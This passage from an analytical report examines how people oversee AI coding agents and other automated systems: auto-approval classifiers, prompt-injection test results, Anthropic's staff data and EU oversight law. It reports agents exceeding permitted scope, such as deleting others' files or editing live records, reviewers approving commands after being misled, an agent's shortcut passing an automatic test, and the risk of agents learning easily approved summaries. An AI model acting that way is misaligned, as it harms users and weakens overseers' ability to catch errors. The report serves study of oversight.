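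The claim about productivity has a similar problem. Among Anthropic's business customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests, but this may partly reflect who chooses auto mode, since developers who already get a lot done with agents have the most to gain from switching the prompts off. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality, and someone has to review the extra ones. A fairer test would look at people who were put in auto mode by the August change rather than choosing it, and compare their work before and after.

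Auto mode still plausibly saves a lot of waiting. According to Vorwerck, the agent now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. A single permission prompt soon after the start could have left the agent idle all night. Vorwerck writes for Anthropic and spoke to satisfied customers, so these results are possible but may not be typical.

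Even these customers kept some human checks. The engineer at Nuro approves each of the agent's comments on colleagues' code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Nobody can take back an embarrassing message once a colleague has read it, even though it may do little damage compared with a deleted database.

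### Automatic review in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI and Cursor, another maker of coding tools, released similar systems in April and June 2026, both called Auto-review.

In Codex, an action needs review only if it would leave the sandbox. A separate agent then decides whether to allow it. Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions, based on OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 actions stay inside the sandbox.
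- The reviewing agent checks the other 720 and approves 713.
- Codex finds a safer alternative to four of the seven it refuses.
- Codex stops and asks the user about the remaining three.

Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times. At 20 seconds each, the interruptions would have taken four hours of attention, compared with a few minutes for three questions.

Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides, so it can read a script that a command is about to run. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They also ran the same test case many times, and took mixed results, such as six approvals and four blocks, as a sign that their instructions were unclear.

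The block rates don't show which product is safer, because each company sends a different selection of actions to its reviewer. Few interruptions are also weak evidence of safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would never interrupt anyone. OpenAI's system refused 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test, but Gomes and McPeak give no comparable figure for Cursor. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer approved commands after testers misled it, and that it never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox.

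### Attacks and firm limits

Coding agents also face prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 720 such attacks on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded, so the protection in this test came almost entirely from the models themselves. In a separate pilot by the AI safety company Apollo Research, auto mode missed 12% of Apollo's synthetic attacks, and 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

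In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article of the same name, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is the better solution. But Willison notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

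Anthropic makes much the same case for firm limits. Any check that relies on a model's judgement will sometimes fail. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request also does little if someone has tricked the user into making a harmful request. A sandbox that blocks the connection works in both cases.

Developers seem to want such limits too. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers in a survey what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Many of the developers found supervising agents mentally demanding, although most said agents had reduced their workload.

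### When the request is ambiguous

Independent researchers used tasks with unclear user instructions and found much higher error rates than Anthropic did. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer cluster. The cluster held both jobs the agent was allowed to cancel and similar ones it had to leave alone.

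Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets. One reason is that the classifier does not check the second tier of actions, edits to files in the project folder, which made up more than a third of all changes. When the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, for example, the agent often edited the file that listed them. Such edits are easy to undo in ordinary source code, but here they changed the records of a running system.

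Even among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that were out of bounds and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks were deliberately ambiguous.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks in November 2026 on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The products' automatic checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. These figures don't rank the products reliably, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions and Claude Code's agent attempted only 24 out-of-scope actions.

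In Codex and Qwen Code, a stronger model missed at least as many out-of-scope actions as the weaker one. In Claude Code it missed far fewer, but only because it refused to answer in the second stage, which the software treats as a block.

The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to delete only the user's own. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose files or jobs the agent could change and where, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

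| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Legitimate actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The extra sentence helped the agents even more than the checkers. When all the tasks were repeated with it, no agent tried to go out of scope in any of the 384 runs. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended exactly as intended rose from 25% to 94%. If the sentence takes a minute to write, writing it takes as much attention as answering three 20-second prompts, and it prevents the mistake instead of relying on someone to catch it.

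A user who saw a prompt to approve deleting a colleague's files might have noticed the mistake, because users know which files are their own. But neither study tested people on these tasks, so there is no evidence that manual approval would have worked better.

Writing the sentence would also be harder for real users than for the researchers, who took it from the answer key. In Yan's experiment with 113 people, rules participants wrote in advance stopped fewer oversteps than approving individual actions or leaving them to an automatic reviewer. People may not think of a limit until they see an agent about to cross it. An agent could help by asking "Only your own files?" before it starts. Yang and colleagues recommend such questions when the scope is unclear, but they did not measure how often an agent would need to ask.

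## Supervising many agents at once: Anthropic's own staff

Auto mode answers most permission prompts, but an agent still stops when it finishes a task, gets stuck or needs a decision that only its user can make. Someone who runs several agents has to attend to each in turn, while any other stopped agents wait. Anthropic has published figures on how this works among its own employees, who probably use agents more heavily than people at almost any other company.

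Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. They drew on staff records, logs of agent sessions, calendars, internal messages, surveys and counts of finished work. They also interviewed 17 employees, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account of the study by 华尔街见闻.

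Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits when readers think that agents could do more if people kept up with them. Researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the report's motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). The figures are still worth examining because few companies have published anything comparable.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

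By August 2026, agents that employees started and directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the researchers added up the running time of these interactive sessions, left out any wait longer than 30 minutes, and compared the total with the number of employees times an assumed 40 hours a week. The figure excludes agents that run without anyone directing them. Dominguez (2026) notes in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that with both kinds included, agent hours overtook human hours in March.

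The ratio of six agent hours per working hour doesn't show how many agents an employee supervises at once. Over a 40-hour week, it comes to 240 agent hours per employee, which could mean six agents running throughout the working week or an average of fewer than one and a half running day and night. The ratio also depends on the assumed 40 hours, and falls to 4.8 if employees work 50.

The researchers left out only the long waits, so shorter ones apparently count as agent hours. An agent that works for two minutes, waits twenty for an answer and works for two more would add 24 minutes to the total. If agents spent 80% of the counted time waiting, they would be active for only 1.2 of the six agent hours per employee hour. But the 80% may include long waits that the six hours already exclude, so the true figure could be anywhere between 1.2 and six.

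### What "80% idle" measures

Press accounts describe the 80% figure in two ways. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, writes that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The article's summary instead attributes 80% of the delays to people. If an agent lost ten minutes of every hour to delays, and people caused eight of those minutes, that would be 80% of the delays but only 13% of the elapsed time.

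The first version is almost certainly right. Dominguez, 华尔街见闻 and Fortin's *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (2026) all describe the figure as the share of an interactive session that the agent spends idle until a person answers.

It is unclear from these accounts whether idle time includes nights and weekends, which could greatly change the results. Suppose an agent works for four hours, with its user answering every question immediately, and then asks something at 5 p.m. as the user leaves. If the user replies at 9 the next morning, the agent has been idle for 16 of 20 hours, or 80%. Excluding waits of more than 30 minutes, the same session would have almost no idle time.

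Even with the overnight waits removed, the idle share is a poor measure of lost work. In the next example, each agent works for a few minutes, needs a reply, and then works again. The person answers requests one after another without a break.

| Agents (illustrative) | Agent's work between replies | Person's time per reply | Replies per hour | Share of time each agent is not working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
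| 3 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 30 | 33% |
| 10 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 30 | 80% |
| 10, twice as fast | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 30 | 90% |
| 10 | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 60 | 60% |

By the fan-out formula, this person can keep 4/2 + 1 = 3 agents busy. The other seven don't increase output, because the person already spends the whole hour answering, but they raise the idle share from 33% to 80%. Faster agents raise the idle share further but not the output, which increases only if the person replies faster.

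The person in this example is the bottleneck, but the 80% idle time doesn't prove it. Someone who gives a single agent four minutes of work and then spends sixteen minutes in a meeting also leaves it idle 80% of the time. That person has attention to spare and could easily run a second agent.

Agents can also reduce the pressure by doing more work between replies. In a 2025 study of its engineers, Anthropic found that Claude Code completed around 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. In the example, if each agent did eight minutes of useful work per reply instead of four, the output of someone with ten agents would double.

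### Waiting without a person

An agent's model is still idle some of the time when another agent replaces the human supervisor. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of an iPhone app in 14.6 hours. A manager agent approved each plan, passed the finished work to two AI reviewers and merged the result before starting the next feature.

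The model was active only 26% of the time. The rest included building the app, running tests, checking the app on a simulated phone, and waiting for a message after an agent had finished its turn. An analysis agent sorted the time into these categories, with an expected error of about 10%. After a few changes to the process, the next run produced twice as many features.

The 26% comes from one developer's log of one night, with a single agent building at a time, so it isn't a benchmark for other projects. But Anthropic's engineers also build and test software, so their agents would spend some time waiting for builds and tests to finish even if every engineer answered instantly.

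### When an idle agent matters

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This is a good objection, because an agent that waits for a reply uses hardly any computing power, and its user may be directing another agent in the meantime. An office printer is also idle for most of the day, and nobody considers this a problem because a printer costs much less than people's time.

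The delay matters when someone needs that particular result soon, such as a fix for a website that is down. The 80% figure includes both these delays and ones that nobody notices.

Waiting for a person's answer may also be worthwhile because the answer improves the work. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the study, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude tended to struggle most with the most complex tasks people gave it, which made human oversight and direction more valuable. He said this in January, and models have improved since, but human direction is still more valuable on the tasks they find hardest.

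### 424 hours of reading a week

The evidence that attention is scarce is stronger for reading. Wilmers and colleagues took the amount of text that agents produced for employees in each department and converted it into reading time. They assumed 0.75 words per token (the unit in which language models process text) and a speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the results for a week of agent use:

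| Department | Hours to read everything | Share of a 40-hour week | Words this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 6.4 million |

A week has 168 hours, so an engineer reading around the clock would need two and a half weeks to read one week's output. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would get through about 2.4% of that week's output.

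Nobody needs to read all of this. Much of an engineer's total is presumably code, commands and intermediate notes, and managers don't read every message their staff write either. But 250 words a minute is a speed for reading ordinary prose, and it is too fast for the parts that need checking, because finding errors takes longer. People who checked web agents' answers took minutes over each and still missed many errors.

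The 424 hours are therefore a bad estimate of how long engineers should spend supervising their agents, but they do show that a person cannot read everything before it takes effect.

### Output per person

Employees produced much more despite the waiting. According to Dominguez, commits (saved sets of code changes) per engineer reached 5.1 times their level in December 2025. Contracts per legal employee rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, deals per salesperson to 1.7 times and hires per recruiter to 1.4 times.

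Anthropic was growing quickly over the same months, and a salesperson closes more deals when the product is popular. The researchers therefore compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet done so. They tracked the same engineers from month to month and adjusted for lasting differences between them and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Commits rose quickly after adoption.

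Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge a remaining problem, which is that people choose when to adopt a tool. An engineer may take up agents just as they start a project that suits them, and the project would then account for some of the increase. The researchers also warn that more code isn't necessarily better code or more valuable to the business. Dominguez trusts the commit figure least of all the study's numbers.

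To test quality, the researchers compared agent-written and handwritten code from the same engineer, in the same month and the same folder. Engineers deleted or reversed both kinds within 90 days at about the same rate. This suggests that agent-written changes are about as reliable on average, but at the same rate, five times as many commits would include five times as many faulty ones. The measure also counts only the faults that somebody noticed, and people who can read only 2.4% of the output may notice fewer.

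So people can be the bottleneck that limits further gains and still get far more done with agents than before.

### When AI made developers slower

A randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found the opposite effect on speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which took place in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers. They worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each expected to take about two hours, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed to use AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

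Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to find out how the developers spent their time. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking for information, and more time writing instructions, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Supervising the AI took more time than the AI saved, as Ephrath had reported for computer assistance in 1980.

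The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and among people who knew their code extremely well, so it is not an estimate of how agents affect developers' speed now. The gap between people's beliefs about their speed and their measured speed is more likely to have lasted. That gap is a reason for caution about the self-reports in Anthropic's study, such as an account executive's estimate that Claude had taken over about 20% of their earlier tasks.

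METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the trial likely understates the benefit. Anthropic's comparison of adopters may overstate it, since the engineers with the most to gain from agents had the most reason to adopt them.

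The researchers also had trouble measuring time for developers who ran several agents at once. If someone directs three agents for an hour while answering email, it is unclear how many minutes each task took. Developers in the first trial often waited for the AI, but at Anthropic the agents sit idle until a developer responds, and hours per task no longer describe the work very well. Future trials could randomise which tools a developer may use for a whole week and compare everything they finish.

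### Every request sounds urgent

Anthropic employees described supervision as a stream of demands. One engineer spoke of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Another compared the agents to children who sound just as alarmed when they need a juice box opened as when they have a bleeding finger.

Hochstein connects this to *Ten challenges for making automation a "team player"*, a paper Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues wrote more than twenty years ago. They argued that an agent needs some idea of what the people around it are doing and intend to do. Without that, it can't judge whether its question is worth interrupting them for right now.

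Better labels could make urgent requests wait much less without anyone working faster. Suppose ten requests arrive together, each takes two minutes to answer, and one is urgent. If a person answers them in random order, the urgent one waits nine minutes on average. If it is reliably labeled, the person can answer it first, and all ten still take twenty minutes. But an agent with information only about its own task can't tell whether another agent's problem is worse, so something else has to compare them.

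Some requests should never have reached the person. Fortin retells a case from the study in which an employee's name stayed on an old document about Claude merchandise. Months after the employee's responsibilities had changed, agents were still sending them requests for T-shirts and mugs. Rejecting each request took only a moment but didn't correct the document.

### Agents that manage agents

Employees responded by building tools, including displays to monitor what was running, and by handing part of the supervision to other agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". In Hochstein's examples, one agent sorts other agents' requests and another reviews their output, while employees write specifications for multi-agent runs or give agents performance reviews.

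Meta-work rose from 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% among infrastructure staff. Bot Mutiny, which relays the Guardian's account, gives the 22% as a share of employees' time and says it comes from chat summaries. A share of sessions can differ widely from a share of time. If someone has two five-minute sessions about managing agents and eight one-hour sessions on other work, meta-work makes up 20% of the sessions but only 2% of the time. The figure also leaves out supervision that happens elsewhere, such as answering an agent's questions during an ordinary coding session, so it may understate the total burden.

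Some of this work soon saves more time than it takes. The number of written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. An instruction that takes ten minutes to write and spares twenty colleagues a one-minute question each week saves that much time in half a week. But instructions go out of date, as the merchandise document did, and somebody has to maintain all 8,500.

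Reviewing agents are harder to assess because their combined value depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they miss the same errors. Two copies of one model are more likely to miss the same errors, which is a good reason to follow Blahunka, who had one reviewing agent from Anthropic and one from OpenAI check each feature.

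People at Anthropic still decide what the agents should work on, write their instructions and answer the questions that reach them. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown, but meeting time is also up 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Hiring managers increasingly look for judgement and autonomy. Hochstein infers that they don't yet trust agents to match a senior engineer's judgement or independence.

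It is still unclear how well the remaining human checks work, because the hours of agent work and the number of commits don't measure how many errors people catch. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish figures on how well they oversee their agents' actions, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Those evaluators could run Mitchell and colleagues' test with planted errors and count how many the reviewing agents find and how many the employees find.

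## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

Anthropic can choose how closely its employees check their agents' work, but organisations that use AI for certain sensitive purposes in the European Union will soon have less choice. Article 14 of the AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts fully automated decisions about people. Neither law sets a minimum time for a check or a share of errors that it must catch, so the effect of these rules depends greatly on how organisations carry out the checks.

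### What the overseer must be able to do

Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that safety law already covers, such as a medical device. A system's autonomy doesn't determine whether it is high-risk. The listed high-risk uses include ranking job applicants, even with a simple program, but not booking holidays or editing a website's code, however long an agent runs alone.

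According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
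- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last item is harder than it sounds, as the Waymo cars that stopped at dark intersections showed.

The organisation that uses the system has a separate duty, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is close to the definition of meaningful intervention given at the start, except that it doesn't mention time. "Support" could include time, but an employer could also take it to mean only technical help.

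Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so it doesn't require a person to approve every output. Having a person monitor the system (on the loop) may be enough where someone can stop or reverse a mistake, but a system that can do lasting harm in one step may need a person to approve its actions first (in the loop).

Remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces on a camera against a list of wanted people, is the exception. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a camera scans 50,000 faces a day and wrongly matches one in 1,000, producing 50 false alarms. If each check takes two minutes, two people spend a combined 200 minutes a day on these false alarms, while one person would spend 100. The extra time is useful only if the second person doesn't just follow the first.

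EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A wrong match can do the most harm in these areas because it can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Article 26 still forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from recorded footage.

### The new dates

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the main rules for high-risk systems would have started to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates:

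| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Act will not apply to systems for the listed uses that are in operation before December 2027, unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030. Private employers therefore have a reason to install CV-ranking tools before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

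One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows them can presume it complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management. Companies therefore still have little guidance on how much oversight is enough.

The delay has not satisfied critics who think the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained time. White & Case agrees that the postponement does not materially reduce the work companies have to do.

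### A right against automated decisions

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Hogan Lovells lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

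The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. If a recruiter clicks "confirm" on every rejection, the employer can argue that a human made the decision and that Article 22 doesn't apply.

The AI Act has no such exemption. In non-binding draft guidelines published in May, the European Commission (2026) takes the position that adding a person doesn't lower a system's legal risk classification. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so it is a condition of compliance, not an exemption. A tool that ranks applicants stays high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision, even when a recruiter always makes the final choice. A searchable CV database that doesn't score applicants can be exempt.

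The Commission's wider package of November 2025 would also loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objects that this would abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions. The Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change in a draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White & Case reported after the July amendment that negotiations on the GDPR were continuing.

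### When human involvement is more than a formality

Courts have treated decisions as automated even when a person was nominally involved. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The ruling led Dutch finance ministers to doubt whether their tax authority's profiling was lawful. Uber claimed that its staff had reviewed decisions to block drivers suspected of fraud, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found earlier in 2023 that this review was little more than a symbolic act.

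Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Dutch guidance from July 2025 similarly requires reviewers to consider relevant factors that the algorithm leaves out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

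Overseers can easily be given formal authority that they then find hard to use. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 and gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The exam regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. In other cases, people have the power to disagree with a system but fear the consequences if it turns out to be right.

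The European Data Protection Supervisor's most practical guidance is its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). This self-assessment tool for EU institutions doesn't determine legal compliance, but it covers the time reviewers need, which Article 26 leaves out. Under the checklist, reviewers should have a maximum workload per shift, do no other tasks while reviewing, and be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. At least two people should independently review decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. The institution should also record every override, plant simulated errors and audit a sample of decisions, such as 10%.

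Many companies are far from this. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) proposes that rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system. A regulator could test this ability by planting errors.

### Screening 1,000 job applications

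Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and an AI recommends rejecting 800 of them, 40 wrongly. The example also assumes the following:

- Without AI, a recruiter needs six minutes per application.
- A nominal check takes 15 seconds. The recruiter looks at the score, clicks "confirm" and notices 5% of the wrong rejections.
- A real check takes three minutes. The recruiter compares the application with the job's requirements, with the AI's summary alongside, and notices 70%.
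- Two people who check the same application make independent mistakes, and one objection is enough to save the applicant.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Recruiters' hours | Share of the 100 hours saved | Wrong rejections corrected, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter without AI | 100 | – | – |
| AI alone | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Nominal check of all 1,000 | 4.2 | 96% | 2 |
| Real check of all 1,000 | 50 | 50% | 28 |
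| Real check of the 800 rejections | 40 | 60% | 28 |
| Two real checks of each rejection | 80 | 20% | 36 |

Properly checking every application halves the saving. Checking only the rejections keeps slightly more of the saving and protects the same applicants, and interviewers will look at the other 200 anyway. A second reviewer takes another 40 hours and corrects eight more mistakes.

These results depend mostly on how long a real check takes compared with doing the work by hand. If a recruiter could screen an application in four minutes without AI, using the AI with real checks of its rejections would save only 40%. A real check can also be much quicker, and 15 seconds may be enough if the AI rejects people only because they lack a compulsory driving licence.

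Compared with the nominal check, real checks of the rejections take about 36 more hours and correct 26 more mistakes, or roughly 1.4 hours per mistake corrected. An employer with plenty of good candidates may not think this worthwhile, since someone else suitable will fill the post, but the rejected applicant may lose a job. The formula for when a check is worth making gives a different result if it includes the applicant's loss, and employers have little reason to include it unless the law makes them.

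An inspector could also tell from the staffing that a check is nominal. If a manager gives one recruiter four hours to review 800 rejections, the recruiter has 18 seconds for each, regardless of training and authority.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require the human contribution to be "meaningful".

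Green first objects that people can't do what these policies expect. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. In experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's predictions about criminal defendants were still less accurate than the algorithm alone. They couldn't judge the algorithm's accuracy, and they responded to its predictions in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants.

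The second objection, which follows from the first, is that officials may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected if they believe a person will catch its errors. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score with secret workings when sentencing, partly because the judges kept their discretion. When such an algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to stop it.

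Green would replace this with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

The evidence on doctors and AI supports Green's doubts about giving humans the final say, but it also includes the Swedish mammography trial, in which a carefully designed division of work did well. Green's proposal would let an agency present such a trial as its evidence. The drawback is that a year-long public review also delays algorithms that would have corrected biased or careless human decisions.

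This criticism applies less to Article 14 than to a rule that relies on oversight alone, because Article 14 treats oversight as a safeguard against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, have been applied. Under the EDPS checklist, which goes further, an institution should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm.

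### Four conditions in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) divide effective oversight into four components: knowledge of what a system can do and how it fails, observation of what it is doing, control over what it may do, and intervention early enough to correct it. They find that developers concentrate on intervention and some forms of control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work.

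Their fieldwork was in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent them all. By chance, this fly moved at nearly the average speed, so the result passed the automatic test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. They had the authority and opportunity to intervene from the start, but nothing in the answer itself showed that they needed to.

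Observing AI agents can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 29 minutes.

A well-chosen display can be much quicker. When an agent analysed how flies walk, the lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. These legs should alternate, so a glance can reveal that the agent is analysing the wrong data. But the plot can still look plausible when every label is off by one frame. This happens when an agent confuses programming languages that number the first video frame 0 with those that number it 1.

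The laboratory also tried giving agents more guidance in advance. In a small experiment, an agent did slightly better with a detailed prompt than with a minimal one, but the detailed prompt used more computing and took scientists time to write. Such guidance moves human work to the start of the task without removing it.

The text of Article 14 covers all four components, since it requires overseers to be able to understand, monitor, override and stop a system. Passi and Singh's study shows that a supplier could provide an explanation, a log and a stop button and still leave the overseer unable to recognise when to press the button. The study is small and doesn't measure how many errors better oversight would prevent.

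### When agent design wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents could weaken oversight in a second way, besides the loss of skills that Bainbridge described. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approvals. If tired users approve confident summaries without reading them carefully, training can reward agents for summaries that are easy to approve. The next version then gets even less scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and have not measured it in a deployed agent.

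Their remedies cover both the design of agents and the organisation of work:

- **Friction at important moments.** Reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- **Fewer, larger decisions.** The agent works within set limits and presents a finished unit of work for review, while software checks whatever needs no judgement.
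- **Monitoring of the reviewer.** An employer plants errors and tracks whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same.
- **Practice and rest.** Reviewers regularly do the task without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- **Independent roles.** The reviewer doesn't profit from approving the output, and the employer doesn't reward speed alone.

Some of these take a lot of time. If the recruiter in the example had to judge every application before seeing the AI's recommendation, screening would again take six minutes per application and the whole saving would disappear. Doing this for only a random 5%, or 50 applications, would keep the recruiter in practice and take five hours. About two of those hours would replace checks that the recruiter was going to make anyway, so the saving would fall from 60 hours to 57.

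Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is also workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. For example, a recruiter who knows that short reviews look suspicious can leave each application open for three minutes while reading something else.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long plan as it acts. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations help but can be wrong, and don't cure fatigue. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on careless approvals could teach the AI the wrong lesson. Their case for changing agent design is strong where developers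 do train on approvals, but nobody has tested whether their full set of remedies works or how much time it takes.

### Friction without safety

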